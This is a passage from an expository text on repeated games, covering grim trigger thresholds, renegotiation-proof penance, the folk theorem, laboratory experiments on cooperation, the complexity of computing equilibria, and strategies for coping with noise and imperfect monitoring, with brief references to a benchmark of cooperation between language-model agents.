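With r = 1.5, the threshold is 0.33 for two players, 0.5 for three, 0.63 for ten and 0.66 for a hundred. It tends to 1/r, or 0.67, as the group grows. It levels off because a player can never gain more than their own unit by withholding, while the loss from a collapse stays at r − 1 per round. At δ = 0.99, full contribution can be an equilibrium in a group of any size if the pot grows by at least about 1.01%. This assumes that everyone notices a single missing contribution, even among a million, and then stops contributing.

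Larger groups raise the threshold here because they divide the pot into smaller shares. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for cooperation between language-model agents, gives Wikipedia and open-source software as examples of public goods. One person's use of an encyclopedia takes nothing away from another's, so it may be more natural to assume that each contribution is worth a fixed amount m to every member. Then r = mn, and the threshold becomes (1 − m)/(m(n − 1)), which falls as the group grows. With m = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for three players and 0.11 for ten.

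### Thresholds in four games used to test AI agents

Tewolde and colleagues test agents on four social dilemmas. Their prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and their public goods game has three players and r = 1.5.

In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Both would like to charge 5, but each gains by undercutting the other by 1, so the only equilibrium is for both to charge 2.

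In the trust game, player 1 has already given player 2 one dollar to invest and decides whether to add another four. Player 2's business quadruples whatever it receives, and player 2 either splits the proceeds or keeps them. Both players choose simultaneously. If player 1 invests and player 2 shares, each gets 10, but player 2 would get 20 by keeping everything. In the stage equilibrium, player 1 holds back the four dollars, player 2 shares nothing, and each ends up with 4.

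In all four games, players using grim trigger punish a deviation by playing the stage equilibrium in every later round. The critical discount factor is the gain from the best one-round deviation divided by the difference between the deviation payoff and the stage-equilibrium payoff.

| Game | Payoff from cooperation | Best one-round deviation | Stage equilibrium | Critical δ | Future loss per point gained at δ = 0.99 |
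|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 99 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0.25 | 297 |
| Trust game (player 2) | 10 | 20 | 4 | 0.625 | 59.4 |
| Public goods, three players | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 99 |

Cooperation in the trust game requires the most patience, but only from player 2. Player 1 has no incentive to deviate, because holding back while player 2 shares earns 6, compared with 10 from cooperating. The traveler's dilemma requires the least patience, because a player who undercuts gains only 1 point and then loses 3 points a round once the price collapses.

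Tewolde and colleagues ran their main experiments at δ = 0.8, above all four thresholds, and showed the agents only the last three rounds. Even with this short memory, punishment under a grim trigger that looks back three rounds continues indefinitely, because the punishment itself fills the record with defections. Their proof that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium relies only on the first few rounds of punishment, which are enough to deter defection even in the trust game. Three rounds at δ = 0.8 have a combined weight of 1.952, so player 2 would gain 10 points by defecting but lose 6 × 1.952 = 11.7.

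### The temptation to forgive

After a defection under grim trigger at δ = 0.99, continuing the punishment gives each player 100 points, while returning to cooperation would give each 300. Subgame perfection only ensures that neither player gains by abandoning the punishment alone. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, object that players who can talk to each other would abandon it together. The defector could propose forgiving the defection just this once, and the victim would gain by agreeing. But if players expect to be forgiven, the threat of punishment no longer deters them from defecting.

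A further test is whether an equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof, meaning that it is subgame perfect and none of its continuations, after any history, is worse for both players than another. Grim trigger fails because both players prefer the cooperative phase to the punishment. Punishing with two rounds of mutual defection fails for the same reason, though skipping those rounds would save each player only about 4 points. Permanent defection passes because it has only one continuation, so the players have no other to renegotiate to.

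Van Damme (1989), in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, showed that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can survive renegotiation, contrary to what Farrell had claimed in early notes on the idea from 1983. The equilibrium uses a punishment that the victim prefers to mutual cooperation. After a defection, the defector cooperates while the victim defects, and then both return to mutual cooperation. The victim earns 5 in the punishment round instead of 3, so it has no reason to skip the punishment.

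The defector must also be willing to carry out this penance. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one round of penance, a player who defects gains 2 and then loses 3 × 0.99 = 2.97. Refusing the penance by defecting again would earn the defector 1 instead of 0, but they would then face the same penance in the next round and lose 2.97 from the delayed return to cooperation. Much the same happens to a player who defects once against tit for tat, except that here the victim's defection does not count as a new offence, so no cycle of retaliation follows.

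Penance can be almost as severe as grim trigger. With a discount factor of 0.99, a defector would accept up to 109 rounds of earning nothing to regain cooperation. At the start of a 109-round penance, the defector's discounted future payoffs total 100.3, compared with 100 under grim trigger.

A penance fixed at one round requires δ of at least 2/3. Farrell and Maskin's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), a short reply to van Damme, reports that renegotiation-proof cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is possible over the same range of discount factors as ordinary subgame perfect cooperation, which in the running example extends down to δ = 0.5. A penance of random length achieves this if both players can see the same coin toss. After each round of penance, the coin toss determines whether the defector is forgiven or serves another round. At δ = 0.5, this penance gives the defector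 a normalised payoff of exactly 1, the same as permanent mutual defection, and gives the victim 4.33.

In Yao and colleagues' Cournot experiment, the cut to a quantity of 2.5 before cooperation resumed was something like penance. Producing 2.5 against a partner's 5 earns 18.75, well below the 28.1 from cooperation, and gives the partner 37.5.

Renegotiation limits cooperation more in other games. In a Cournot duopoly, a firm can punish its rival by sharply raising output, but this lowers its own profit too. Farrell and Maskin find that the firms can still share the monopoly profit, provided that each gets more than a ninth of it. When firms compete on price instead, each must get almost a third of it. Without renegotiation, sufficiently patient firms could sustain any split that left both with some profit.

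Their most extreme example is a version of rock, paper, scissors in which a win is worth 1 and a loss or tie is worth 0. Playing at random gives each player a third of a point on average, while taking turns to win gives each about half. Patient players could sustain turn-taking by threatening to go back to random play. However, holding one player to a low payoff means the other gets no more, so no punishment can reward the punisher, and players who can renegotiate cannot sustain anything better than random play. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that such cases are exceptional, because for almost all payoffs in a finite two-player game, some efficient equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof when δ is close enough to 1.

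*A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) gives a counterexample to a step in Farrell and Maskin's proof of their general sufficient conditions, and repairs the proof by making the conditions slightly stricter. The penance equilibrium in the running example doesn't depend on that proof, because the payoff comparisons above establish it directly.

Farrell and Maskin think the test itself may be too lenient, because the players might switch to an entirely different equilibrium that both prefer. Penance in the prisoner's dilemma passes this stricter standard too, because no feasible outcome would make both players better off at any stage. One could instead argue that past actions should not affect what the players do next, but Farrell and Maskin point out that this would rule out every threat, and with it any cooperation that depends on repetition. They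 think past play can affect which player a continuation favours, but can't make the two accept something that is worse for both.

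## Why a patient game has many equilibria, and which one is played

At δ = 0.99, two players in the running example can be in equilibrium while defecting forever, cooperating under grim trigger, or cooperating under any of several milder punishments. There are infinitely many other equilibria, and some split the payoffs very unequally. The folk theorem describes which payoffs are possible in equilibrium. It got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published a proof.

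### The folk theorem

The players' normalised payoffs in any equilibrium must meet two conditions. First, they must be feasible, meaning that they are a weighted average of the four payoff pairs in the matrix. On a graph of Row's payoff against Column's, the feasible pairs fill a four-sided figure with corners at (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1). Second, each player must get at least the minmax payoff of 1, which rules out a third of the figure's area. The most one player can get is then 4.33, which leaves the other with 1.

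Conversely, by the folk theorem, any feasible payoffs above the minmax level are equilibrium payoffs if the discount factor δ is close enough to 1.

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used the simplest threat. The players follow a plan that gives each of them more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game does, and if anyone departs from the plan, they play that stage equilibrium forever. Suppose a player can gain at most G in one round by departing. Let v be the normalised payoff that the plan promises from the next round on, and e the payoff in the stage equilibrium. The player has no reason to depart if

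(1 − δ)G ≤ δ(v − e).

As δ approaches 1, the left side approaches zero and the right side approaches v − e, which is positive, so the condition holds for every δ close enough to 1. The threat is credible because playing a stage equilibrium forever is itself an equilibrium of the repeated game.

"Close enough to 1" is vague, but in the running example we can calculate which payoffs a discount factor of 0.99 allows. Suppose that a public random number tells the players before each round which pair of actions to play, so that the expected payoffs are the same in every round. A player whose expected payoff is v can gain at most 2 by disobeying, and then loses v − 1 in every later round, so neither player gains by disobeying if v is at least 1 + 2/99, or about 1.02, for both. Every feasible pair of payoffs in which both players get at least 1.02 is therefore an equilibrium outcome, and these pairs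 cover 98% of the feasible area above the minmax level. At δ = 0.6, the same argument requires at least 2.33 for each player, and the pairs cover only 11% of that area.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the stage equilibrium already holds both players to their minmax payoffs, so no threat can be harsher than Friedman's. Other games allow harsher threats. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give the example of a duopoly in which firms choose quantities. In the Cournot game from Yao and colleagues' experiment, each firm earns 25 in the stage equilibrium. If one firm could commit to its quantity first, it would produce 7.5 and earn 28.1, and the other would do best to produce 3.75 and earn 14.1. Friedman's threat can't sustain this result, called the Stackelberg outcome, because the second firm would earn more by returning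 to the stage equilibrium. A harsher threat is possible because that firm's minmax payoff is 0. If its rival produces 15, it can't sell any quantity at a profit.

In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for two players, both switch to their minmax actions for a fixed number of rounds after any deviation, then return to the plan. Anyone who deviates during the punishment restarts it. In the Cournot game at δ = 0.99, one round of punishment is enough. Both firms produce 15 and lose 225 each, if we take the payoff formula literally and let the price fall below zero. The larger firm could gain at most 3.5 by departing from the plan, and would then lose about 250 from the punishment. Once the punishment is due, carrying it out is worth −225 + 99 × 14.06 = 1,167 points to the smaller firm. Producing nothing instead would save it 225 points in that round, but it would face the same punishment a round later,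 making its total 1% lower.

The minmax payoff can be even lower if punishers act at random. In Farrell and Maskin's version of rock, paper, scissors, a player can beat a predictable punisher every time but wins only a third of the rounds against a random one. Fudenberg and Maskin show that such punishments can work even when players see each other's actions but not the probabilities behind them.

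With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition. It may be impossible to hold everyone to their minmax payoff at once, so the players who carry out a punishment need a reward afterwards. That is possible if the players' payoffs can vary independently. Suppose instead that three players each choose A or B, and all get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently, but then they get 0 as well. However the three randomise, at least two of them each put a probability of at least one half on the same option, and the remaining player can get at least 0.25 on average by choosing it too. So no equilibrium can give an average payoff below 0.25 at any δ below 1, although the minmax payoff is 0. Fudenberg and Maskin regard games where the theorem fails as quite degenerate.

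Requiring threats to be credible does little to narrow the range of equilibrium payoffs. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1990) gives conditions under which Nash and subgame perfect equilibria have the same payoffs even when δ is below 1. Assuming a long but finite game in which each player slightly suspects the other of being irrational doesn't help much either. The 1986 paper shows that a theorist can obtain almost any payoffs above the minmax level in such a game by choosing which kind of irrationality the players suspect.

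### An equilibrium that exploits one player

Suppose that Row and Column repeat a cycle of five rounds. Row defects in the first three and cooperates in the last two, while Column cooperates in all five. If either departs from this cycle, both defect forever. Row averages (3 × 5 + 2 × 3)/5 = 4.2 points a round and Column averages (2 × 3)/5 = 1.2. This is a very poor deal for Column, but still better than the 1 point a round it would get if both always defected.

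Whether Column will stick to the cycle depends on the order of the rounds as well as the averages, because Column discounts later payoffs. The table shows Column's discounted total from each point in the cycle at δ = 0.99.

| Round of cycle | Row | Column | Column's total from continuing | Column's total from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates | 118.2 | 100 |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 119.4 | 100 |
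| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 120.6 | 100 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 121.8 | 104 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 120.0 | 104 |

Column loses by defecting at any point. Row's total is always at least 418 from continuing the cycle and at most 104 from departing from it. The punishment is the same as under grim trigger, so the cycle is also a subgame perfect equilibrium.

Column can't force a fairer split in this equilibrium by refusing to cooperate, because Row's strategy is to defect forever after a refusal, and an equilibrium takes the other player's strategy as given. If Column defected in the first round, Column would lose about 18 points from permanent defection and Row would lose about 321, so Row has far more reason to give in. But the definition of equilibrium doesn't account for bluffs or standoffs, and it doesn't explain how Row came to have the better role.

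This arrangement needs more patience than equal cooperation does. Below a δ of about 0.95, Column would do better to defect in the fifth round, take 5 points and accept permanent defection afterwards. Raising the discount factor from 0.6 to 0.99 therefore allows exploitation as well as cooperation. A reader could not detect the exploitation from the usual summary numbers, because the two players cooperate in 70% of their choices and close 85% of the gap between the stage equilibrium and the social optimum.

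### How likely a cooperative partner has to be

The economist Jean Tirole called the number of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". Economists often narrow them down by assuming that the players will settle on an equilibrium if no other outcome would be better for both. That assumption leaves out the risk that one player will try for such an equilibrium and the other won't.

To measure the risk, suppose that Row is choosing between grim trigger and always defecting, and thinks that Column has made one of the same two choices. Row's discounted totals at δ = 0.99 are:

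| | Column plays grim trigger | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays grim trigger** | 300 | 99 |
| **Row always defects** | 104 | 100 |

Against a grim-trigger partner, Row gains 196 by cooperating. Against a partner who always defects, Row loses 1, the cost of a single round as the sucker. If p is the probability that Column plays grim trigger, cooperation pays when 196p is at least 1 − p, which means that p is at least 1/197. For any payoffs, the condition is

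p ≥ (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − P)δ/(1 − δ) − (T − R)],

provided that δ is high enough for grim trigger to be an equilibrium.

| δ | Lowest probability of a grim-trigger partner at which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | certainty |
| 0.6 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.75 | 1 in 5 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 17 |
| 0.95 | 1 in 37 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 197 |

The case of 1 in 2 has a name. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called a strategy risk dominant if it is a best response to a partner who is equally likely to choose either of two strategies. Setting p to one half and solving for δ shows that cooperation is risk dominant when

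δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S),

which is 3/5 = 0.6 in the running example. This threshold is always higher than grim trigger's own, which was 0.5, because it includes S. The ordinary threshold leaves S out since a player who is sure of the partner never expects to receive it. At δ = 0.99, S would have to fall from 0 to below −195 before cooperation stopped being risk dominant.

The calculation depends on which strategies Row considers possible, because Row has reason to cooperate only if its partner is likely enough to retaliate. A tit-for-tat partner gives the same numbers as a grim-trigger partner, but Row would gain 200 points by defecting forever against a partner who always cooperates. If Row thought that unconditional cooperators were as common as grim-trigger players, always defecting would be the better of the two strategies, even at δ = 0.99.

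### Experiments with random and fixed endings

In the first experiments with random endings, around 1980, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan found only weak effects of the continuation probability. In one study, first-round cooperation rose from 19% to 36% as δ went from 0.105 to 0.895, and in another it did not rise steadily. The participants played against the experimenter, and their pay was not proportional to the points they earned. They also played only one repeated game under each condition, so they had little chance to learn.

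In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play against each other for money. In half of the sessions, a four-sided die determined whether each match continued after a round, with a continuation probability δ of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, matches had a known length of one, two or four rounds, equal to the expected lengths under the die. No student met the same partner in two matches. This design separates the effect of having no known last round from the effect of having more rounds to play.

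The number of rounds and the chance of further play both seem to matter, but the chance of further play matters more towards the end. After the first three matches, students cooperated in 46% of first rounds in games with δ = 3/4, compared with 35% in four-round games. By the fourth round the rates were 35% and 11%, the latter close to the rate in single-round games. The theory predicts no cooperation in games of fixed length, so it is wrong about the early rounds, although students in those games cooperated less as they gained experience.

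Dal Bó also used two payoff matrices that differ only slightly but have critical discount factors of 0.54 and 0.45. At δ = 1/2, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only under the second. The students reached mutual cooperation in 3% of rounds under the first matrix and 19% under the second. Because the matches had the same expected length, this is good evidence that equilibrium conditions matter, though 19% is a small share.

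Every ten seconds, a screen at the front of the room showed a random number between 1 and 1,000 that the students could use to coordinate. Folk-theorem proofs often assume this kind of public signal, but Dal Bó reports that the students ignored it.

### Pooled results and how close they come to 0.99

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. The data covered 32 treatments, each with a different combination of payoffs and continuation probability, and participants played at least seven matches in each. By the seventh match, 14% of participants cooperated in the first round when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 49% did when it could. The rates were 16% when cooperation was not risk dominant and 56% when it was, rising to 20% and 63% by the fifteenth match.

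So even when cooperation is risk dominant, many people defect. The belief threshold p gives a finer prediction because it can take any value between 0 and 1. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that cooperation becomes more common as this threshold falls, especially once it is below one half. The table applies their formula to eight of the treatments. To compare treatments with different payoff scales, it expresses the gain from defecting on a cooperator (T − R) and the loss from cooperating with a defector (P − S) as multiples of the value of cooperation (R − P). In the running example, these multiples are 1 and 0.5.

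| δ | Gain from defecting | Loss from being exploited | Probability of a grim-trigger partner needed | Cooperation in first round of seventh match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1.3% | 87% |
| 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 5% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 10% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 11% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 22% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 23% | 44% |
| 0.875 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 35% | 30% |
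| 0.75 | 1 | 8 | 80% | 0% |

The treatment in the last row is equivalent to the running example with S = −15 instead of 0. Grim trigger is still comfortably an equilibrium, since its threshold remains 0.5. Yet none of the 20 students cooperated in the first round of the seventh match, presumably because few would risk losing so much to a stranger.

The order of the rows also shows that δ alone predicts cooperation poorly. Only 36 participants played at 0.95, the highest continuation probability in the pooled data, and they cooperated less than participants who played at 0.875 with more favourable payoffs. When Dal Bó and Fréchette asked participants at 0.95 to specify complete strategies, an estimated 22% chose to always defect, although a 10% chance of meeting a grim-trigger partner would have been enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

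The highest discount factor in the pooled data is 0.95, which implies an expected 20 rounds per match, compared with 100 at δ = 0.99. The average match in the data lasted 3.1 rounds and the longest lasted 69. At 0.99, about half of all matches would reach 69 rounds. Axelrod's second tournament had a continuation probability of 0.99654, or 289 expected rounds, but its 62 entrants submitted programs instead of playing round by round.

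Such an experiment would be awkward to run with people because the effect of δ is small in the first match and grows with experience, and fifteen matches at 0.99 would take 1,500 rounds on average. For the payoffs that Roth and Murnighan used, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 adds about 13 percentage points to cooperation in the first match and 61 in the fifteenth. The belief threshold of 1 in 197 suggests that experienced people would mostly cooperate in the running example, but this is an extrapolation, since the lowest threshold in the pooled data is about 1 in 80.

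Experience can also make groups diverge. Participants whose last partner had cooperated in the first round were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of their next match, usually with someone else. A previous match of 15 rounds instead of five added another 6 points. If people's initial beliefs are close to the threshold, a few early encounters could determine whether a group ends up cooperating or defecting.

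Always defect, grim trigger and tit for tat together account for most of the subjects' behaviour in 15 of the 17 treatments for which Dal Bó and Fréchette report estimates. This makes the two-strategy calculation more reasonable than it might look, since in most treatments almost no one cooperated unconditionally.

### Playing against a partner who is certain to punish

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, tested whether doubt about the partner is the only thing that keeps people from following the threshold exactly. They had 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, play 24 games against a program, and removed that doubt by telling the students that it played grim trigger and showing them its next move before each choice. The payoffs for defecting on a cooperator, mutual cooperation and mutual defection were 120, 75 and 30, so a student should always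 cooperate if δ is above 0.5 and always defect if it is below. The six values of δ ran from 0.1 to 0.7.

First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at 0.7. This is a much stronger response than in experiments where people play each other, which suggests that uncertainty about the partner explains part of the defection in those experiments. But only 65% of all choices were optimal, and only two of the 100 students played optimally throughout. Even at 0.7, almost a quarter defected in the first round against a partner that was certain to reward cooperation.

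The students also made mistakes later in the games. More than half cooperated at least once after defecting, which can't raise a player's payoff against grim trigger. Others cooperated at first and then defected, which Duffy and colleagues call sniping. They suspect these students were trying to guess the last round, when defection goes unpunished. Students who did well on a test of careful reasoning went back to cooperating less often but sniped more. At δ = 0.7, a defection has a 30% chance of falling in the last round. At 0.99 the chance is 1%, so sniping would be a much worse gamble, though people might still try it after a hundred rounds.

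### Computing an equilibrium

An artificial agent in an unfamiliar game has to find an equilibrium before it can play one. In two-player games, repetition makes this easier because, by the folk theorem, it adds so many equilibria. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) gives a method for finding one whose running time grows only as a power of the size of the game. The method uses minmax payoffs, which are easy to compute with two players because one player is trying to minimise what the other gets. The players follow a schedule of actions that gives each more than their minmax payoff, and switch to the minmax punishment if either departs from the schedule.

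Their method scores a game by its long-run average payoff, so it does not cover discounting, where a punishment may be too weak or come too late to deter cheating. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2018) handles any discount factor and also requires threats to be credible. Its algorithm starts with a box containing all possible payoffs, repeatedly divides it into smaller boxes, and discards those that cannot contain an equilibrium. It then uses the remaining boxes to find strategies that an agent with finite memory can carry out.

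With three or more players, the problem is much harder. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) begin *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* by showing that even the minmax payoff is hard to compute. They construct a game in which two players can hold the third to the lowest possible payoff only if the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no linked points match. Deciding whether such a colouring exists is a standard example of a problem with no known efficient solution.

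An agent might find another equilibrium without computing any punishment. Borgs and colleagues rule this out as a general method by adding a kibitzer, an onlooker who offers unwanted advice, to an ordinary one-round game. In each round, the kibitzer picks one player and names an alternative action. If that action would have earned the player more, the player pays the kibitzer the difference. If it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player the difference. The other players get nothing.

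Every player can avoid losing on average by choosing a best response to the others, and the kibitzer can do so by copying a player's own choices. The payments sum to zero, so everyone must average exactly zero in any equilibrium of the repeated game. The kibitzer could earn more than zero in any round where the players were not in a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so they must play such an equilibrium in every round. Finding one is believed to be intractable even for two players, and so is finding an equilibrium of the repeated game with the kibitzer. The result also covers approximate equilibria and discount factors close to 1, so it applies at a δ of 0.99.

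Halpern, Pass and Seeman (*The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, 2013) accept Borgs and colleagues' proof but dispute what it implies. They argue that if efficient computation matters because players have limited computing power, then a player who considers deviating should face the same limit. Borgs and colleagues allow any deviation, however hard it is to compute, and assume that players can't remember earlier calculations. Halpern and colleagues change both assumptions and obtain an algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

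In Halpern and colleagues' construction, the players start by following a fixed schedule of actions. If one of them deviates, the others use their moves in the game to send each other encrypted messages and agree on a secret random number. They use this number to coordinate a punishment that looks random to the deviator. The best punishment is easy to compute when the punishers can coordinate in this way, which removes the difficulty with the minmax payoff. A deviator with unlimited computing power could break the encryption and predict the punishment, but one with realistic limits can't, assuming that public-key encryption is secure. To make the threats credible, Halpern and colleagues limit the length of the punishment and have the players change their keys regularly.

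The algorithm assigns every player a part in the same equilibrium. Agents with separate owners might compute different equilibria, even in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, where the computation is trivial. If Row starts the five-round cycle in which it defects three times while Column plays ordinary grim trigger, Column defects from the second round on and Row treats that as a breach. Both then defect forever, although each player's strategy is part of an equilibrium that would leave both better off.

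## Mistakes and misread actions

Two players who have settled on the same cooperative equilibrium can still lose it by accident. A player might press the wrong button, or cooperate and be misread. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, call the chance of an accident the noise level. Suppose each player has a 1% chance per round of doing the opposite of what they intended, and both players see each other's actions but not the intentions behind them. A match at δ = 0.99 then contains two accidents on average.

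### Grim trigger and tit for tat with 1% errors

Under grim trigger, the first accident ends cooperation for good. Both players act as intended with probability 0.99² = 0.9801, so the chance of at least one error is 1.99% per round, and the first error comes after about 1/0.0199 = 50 rounds on average. To find how much of the game's weight falls before the breakdown, multiply each round's weight by the chance that no error has happened in any earlier round:

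0.01 × [1 + (0.99 × 0.9801) + (0.99 × 0.9801)² + …] = 0.01/(1 − 0.9703) = 0.337.

The cooperative phase, including the round of the error, carries only about 34% of the discounted weight. Each player's normalised payoff drops from 3 to 1.69. Grim trigger remains an equilibrium, because deliberate defection gains about 2 points but almost certainly loses the 66 points that cooperation is still worth.

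A breakdown in cooperation does more harm when players are more patient, because they care more about the long stretch that follows it. The cooperative phase before the breakdown has 85% of the discounted weight at δ = 0.9, 34% at 0.99 and 5% at 0.999. A language-model agent that held one defection against its partner over a long history would have the same problem.

Tit for tat does better, but if Row defects by accident, the two players then take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round. This alternation lasts until the next error. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by mistake, both return to cooperation, but if the player who was about to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting until another error.

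In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternation, which gives each player an average of (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 per round. Rarer errors make each phase last longer but don't raise this average. With discounting at δ = 0.99, the average is 2.53, because the game starts in cooperation and the early rounds count most.

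Tit for tat isn't an equilibrium here either. A player who always tried to cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner would get 2.96, because the feuds would end after one retaliation.

### Three repairs and what they cost

In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compare tit for tat with added generosity, tit for tat with added contrition, and the rule win-stay, lose-shift (also known as Pavlov).

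Generous tit for tat sometimes cooperates after a defection. A partner who defects once gains 2, but loses 3 only if the strategy retaliates, so forgiving too often would make defection worthwhile. Without discounting, the strategy can safely forgive at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) of defections, or one in three. At δ = 0.99 the limit is slightly lower, at 32.7%.

A contrite player who defects by accident accepts the other player's retaliation and does not retaliate in turn. The same one-round penance that makes cooperation renegotiation-proof also restores cooperation after an accident.

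Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0. If Row defects by accident, Row then defects again and Column switches to defection. Both earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation.

The table compares pairs that use the same strategy. The last column ignores further errors.

| Strategy of both players | Points the pair loses per accident | Payoff per round at δ = 0.99 with 1% errors | Later loss to a player who defects once on purpose to gain 2 |
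|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 2.99 | 0 |
| Contrite tit for tat | 2 | 2.98 | 2.97 |
| Generous tit for tat (forgives a third) | 3 on average | 2.97 | 1.98 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 | 2.95 | 1.98 |
| Two rounds of mutual defection | 9 | 2.92 | 3.94 |
| Tit for tat | grows until the next error | 2.53 | 2.97 |
| Grim trigger | all later cooperation | 1.69 | 198 |

All the repairs recover nearly all the payoff lost to errors, so the choice between them depends on what else a player might face. Against a partner who always defects, a generous player gets 0 in a third of the rounds and averages 0.67 instead of 1. Win-stay, lose-shift averages only 0.5 because it cooperates every second round. In the running example, it also narrowly fails to deter defection at any δ below 1, for the same reason that one round of mutual defection did, though it would work with a smaller temptation.

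Contrition looks best in the table, but it depends on both players agreeing about what happened. If Column misreads Row's cooperation as defection and retaliates, Row sees an unprovoked defection and has no reason to be contrite. Row defects in return, and the usual cycle of retaliation begins. Generosity works in this case too, because a generous player doesn't need to know whose mistake it was.

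Wu and Axelrod find that generous tit for tat is highly effective among players who have not adapted to noise. Among players who have adapted, contrite tit for tat is even more effective at restoring cooperation. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) reports that the rule was unexpectedly successful in evolutionary simulations, where strategies that earn more become more common and mutation adds new ones. One of its advantages is that it exploits unconditional cooperators. If it defects against one by accident, it earns 5, so it keeps defecting.

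### Price wars without cheaters

Players often can't see each other's actions, only a result that depends partly on luck. Monitoring is called public if everyone sees the same result. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies firms that agree to restrict output but see only the market price. A low price could mean that a firm overproduced or that demand was weak.

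In one model of collusion, firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price falls below it, they all start a price war, producing the higher Cournot quantities for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again. A firm that overproduces earns more in the short run but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium these two effects balance, so no firm overproduces.

Weak demand can still set off price wars, which every firm joins even though it knows that nobody cheated. No firm gains by staying out alone, since the others are playing the stage equilibrium. If the firms agreed to ignore low prices whenever they were confident that nobody had cheated, each could overproduce without being punished, and that confidence would no longer be justified. Firms that choose the trigger and the length of the price wars to maximise profit also restrict output less than a monopolist would,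 because this weakens the temptation to cheat, so fewer and shorter wars are enough to deter it.

Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices, a 2.5% chance of a trigger in each normal week and price wars that last ten weeks. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99, their formula implies that firms starting in a normal week keep about 81% of the gain from collusion. In this model, recurring price wars hold the cartel together, whereas regulators had tended to read them as a sign that collusion was failing and needed no intervention.

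A simpler case shows why patience doesn't remove the cost. Suppose that two players in the prisoner's dilemma see a shared signal, which is bad with probability 10% if both cooperate and 50% if one defects. Defecting gains 2 and raises the chance of punishment by 40 percentage points, so the punishment must cost each player at least 2/0.4 = 5 points. Even if both always cooperate, they suffer it after 10% of rounds, which costs 0.5 a round and leaves each with 2.5. In general the loss per round is

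(T − R)/(b/a − 1),

where a is the probability of a bad signal under cooperation and b the probability when one player defects. The discount factor doesn't appear. It only has to be high enough for the players to have 5 points to lose, which 0.99 easily is.

The loss is unavoidable here because the players can't tell from the signal who defected, so both have to suffer. If they could, they could punish the suspect by giving the other player a better deal, as in a penance, and little total payoff would be lost. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) generalize this idea in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*. Their central condition requires action profiles from which, for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by the other. Under their conditions, sufficiently patient players can again sustain any feasible payoffs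 above the minmax level.

The prisoner's dilemma with slips meets this condition, since a defection by Row looks different from a defection by Column even if some defections are accidents. The condition fails when firms see only a market price that depends on total output, because an extra unit from one firm has the same effect on the price as an extra unit from another. The theorem also describes only what happens as the discount factor approaches 1, so it doesn't guarantee that 0.99 is high enough in a given game.

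### When each player sees something different

Monitoring is private if each player gets their own signal. Dal Bó and Fréchette give the example, from the economist George Stigler, of firms that post prices but offer secret discounts. Each firm sees only its own sales, which may fall because of a rival's discount or because of bad luck. (Gossip about a partner is another private signal.)

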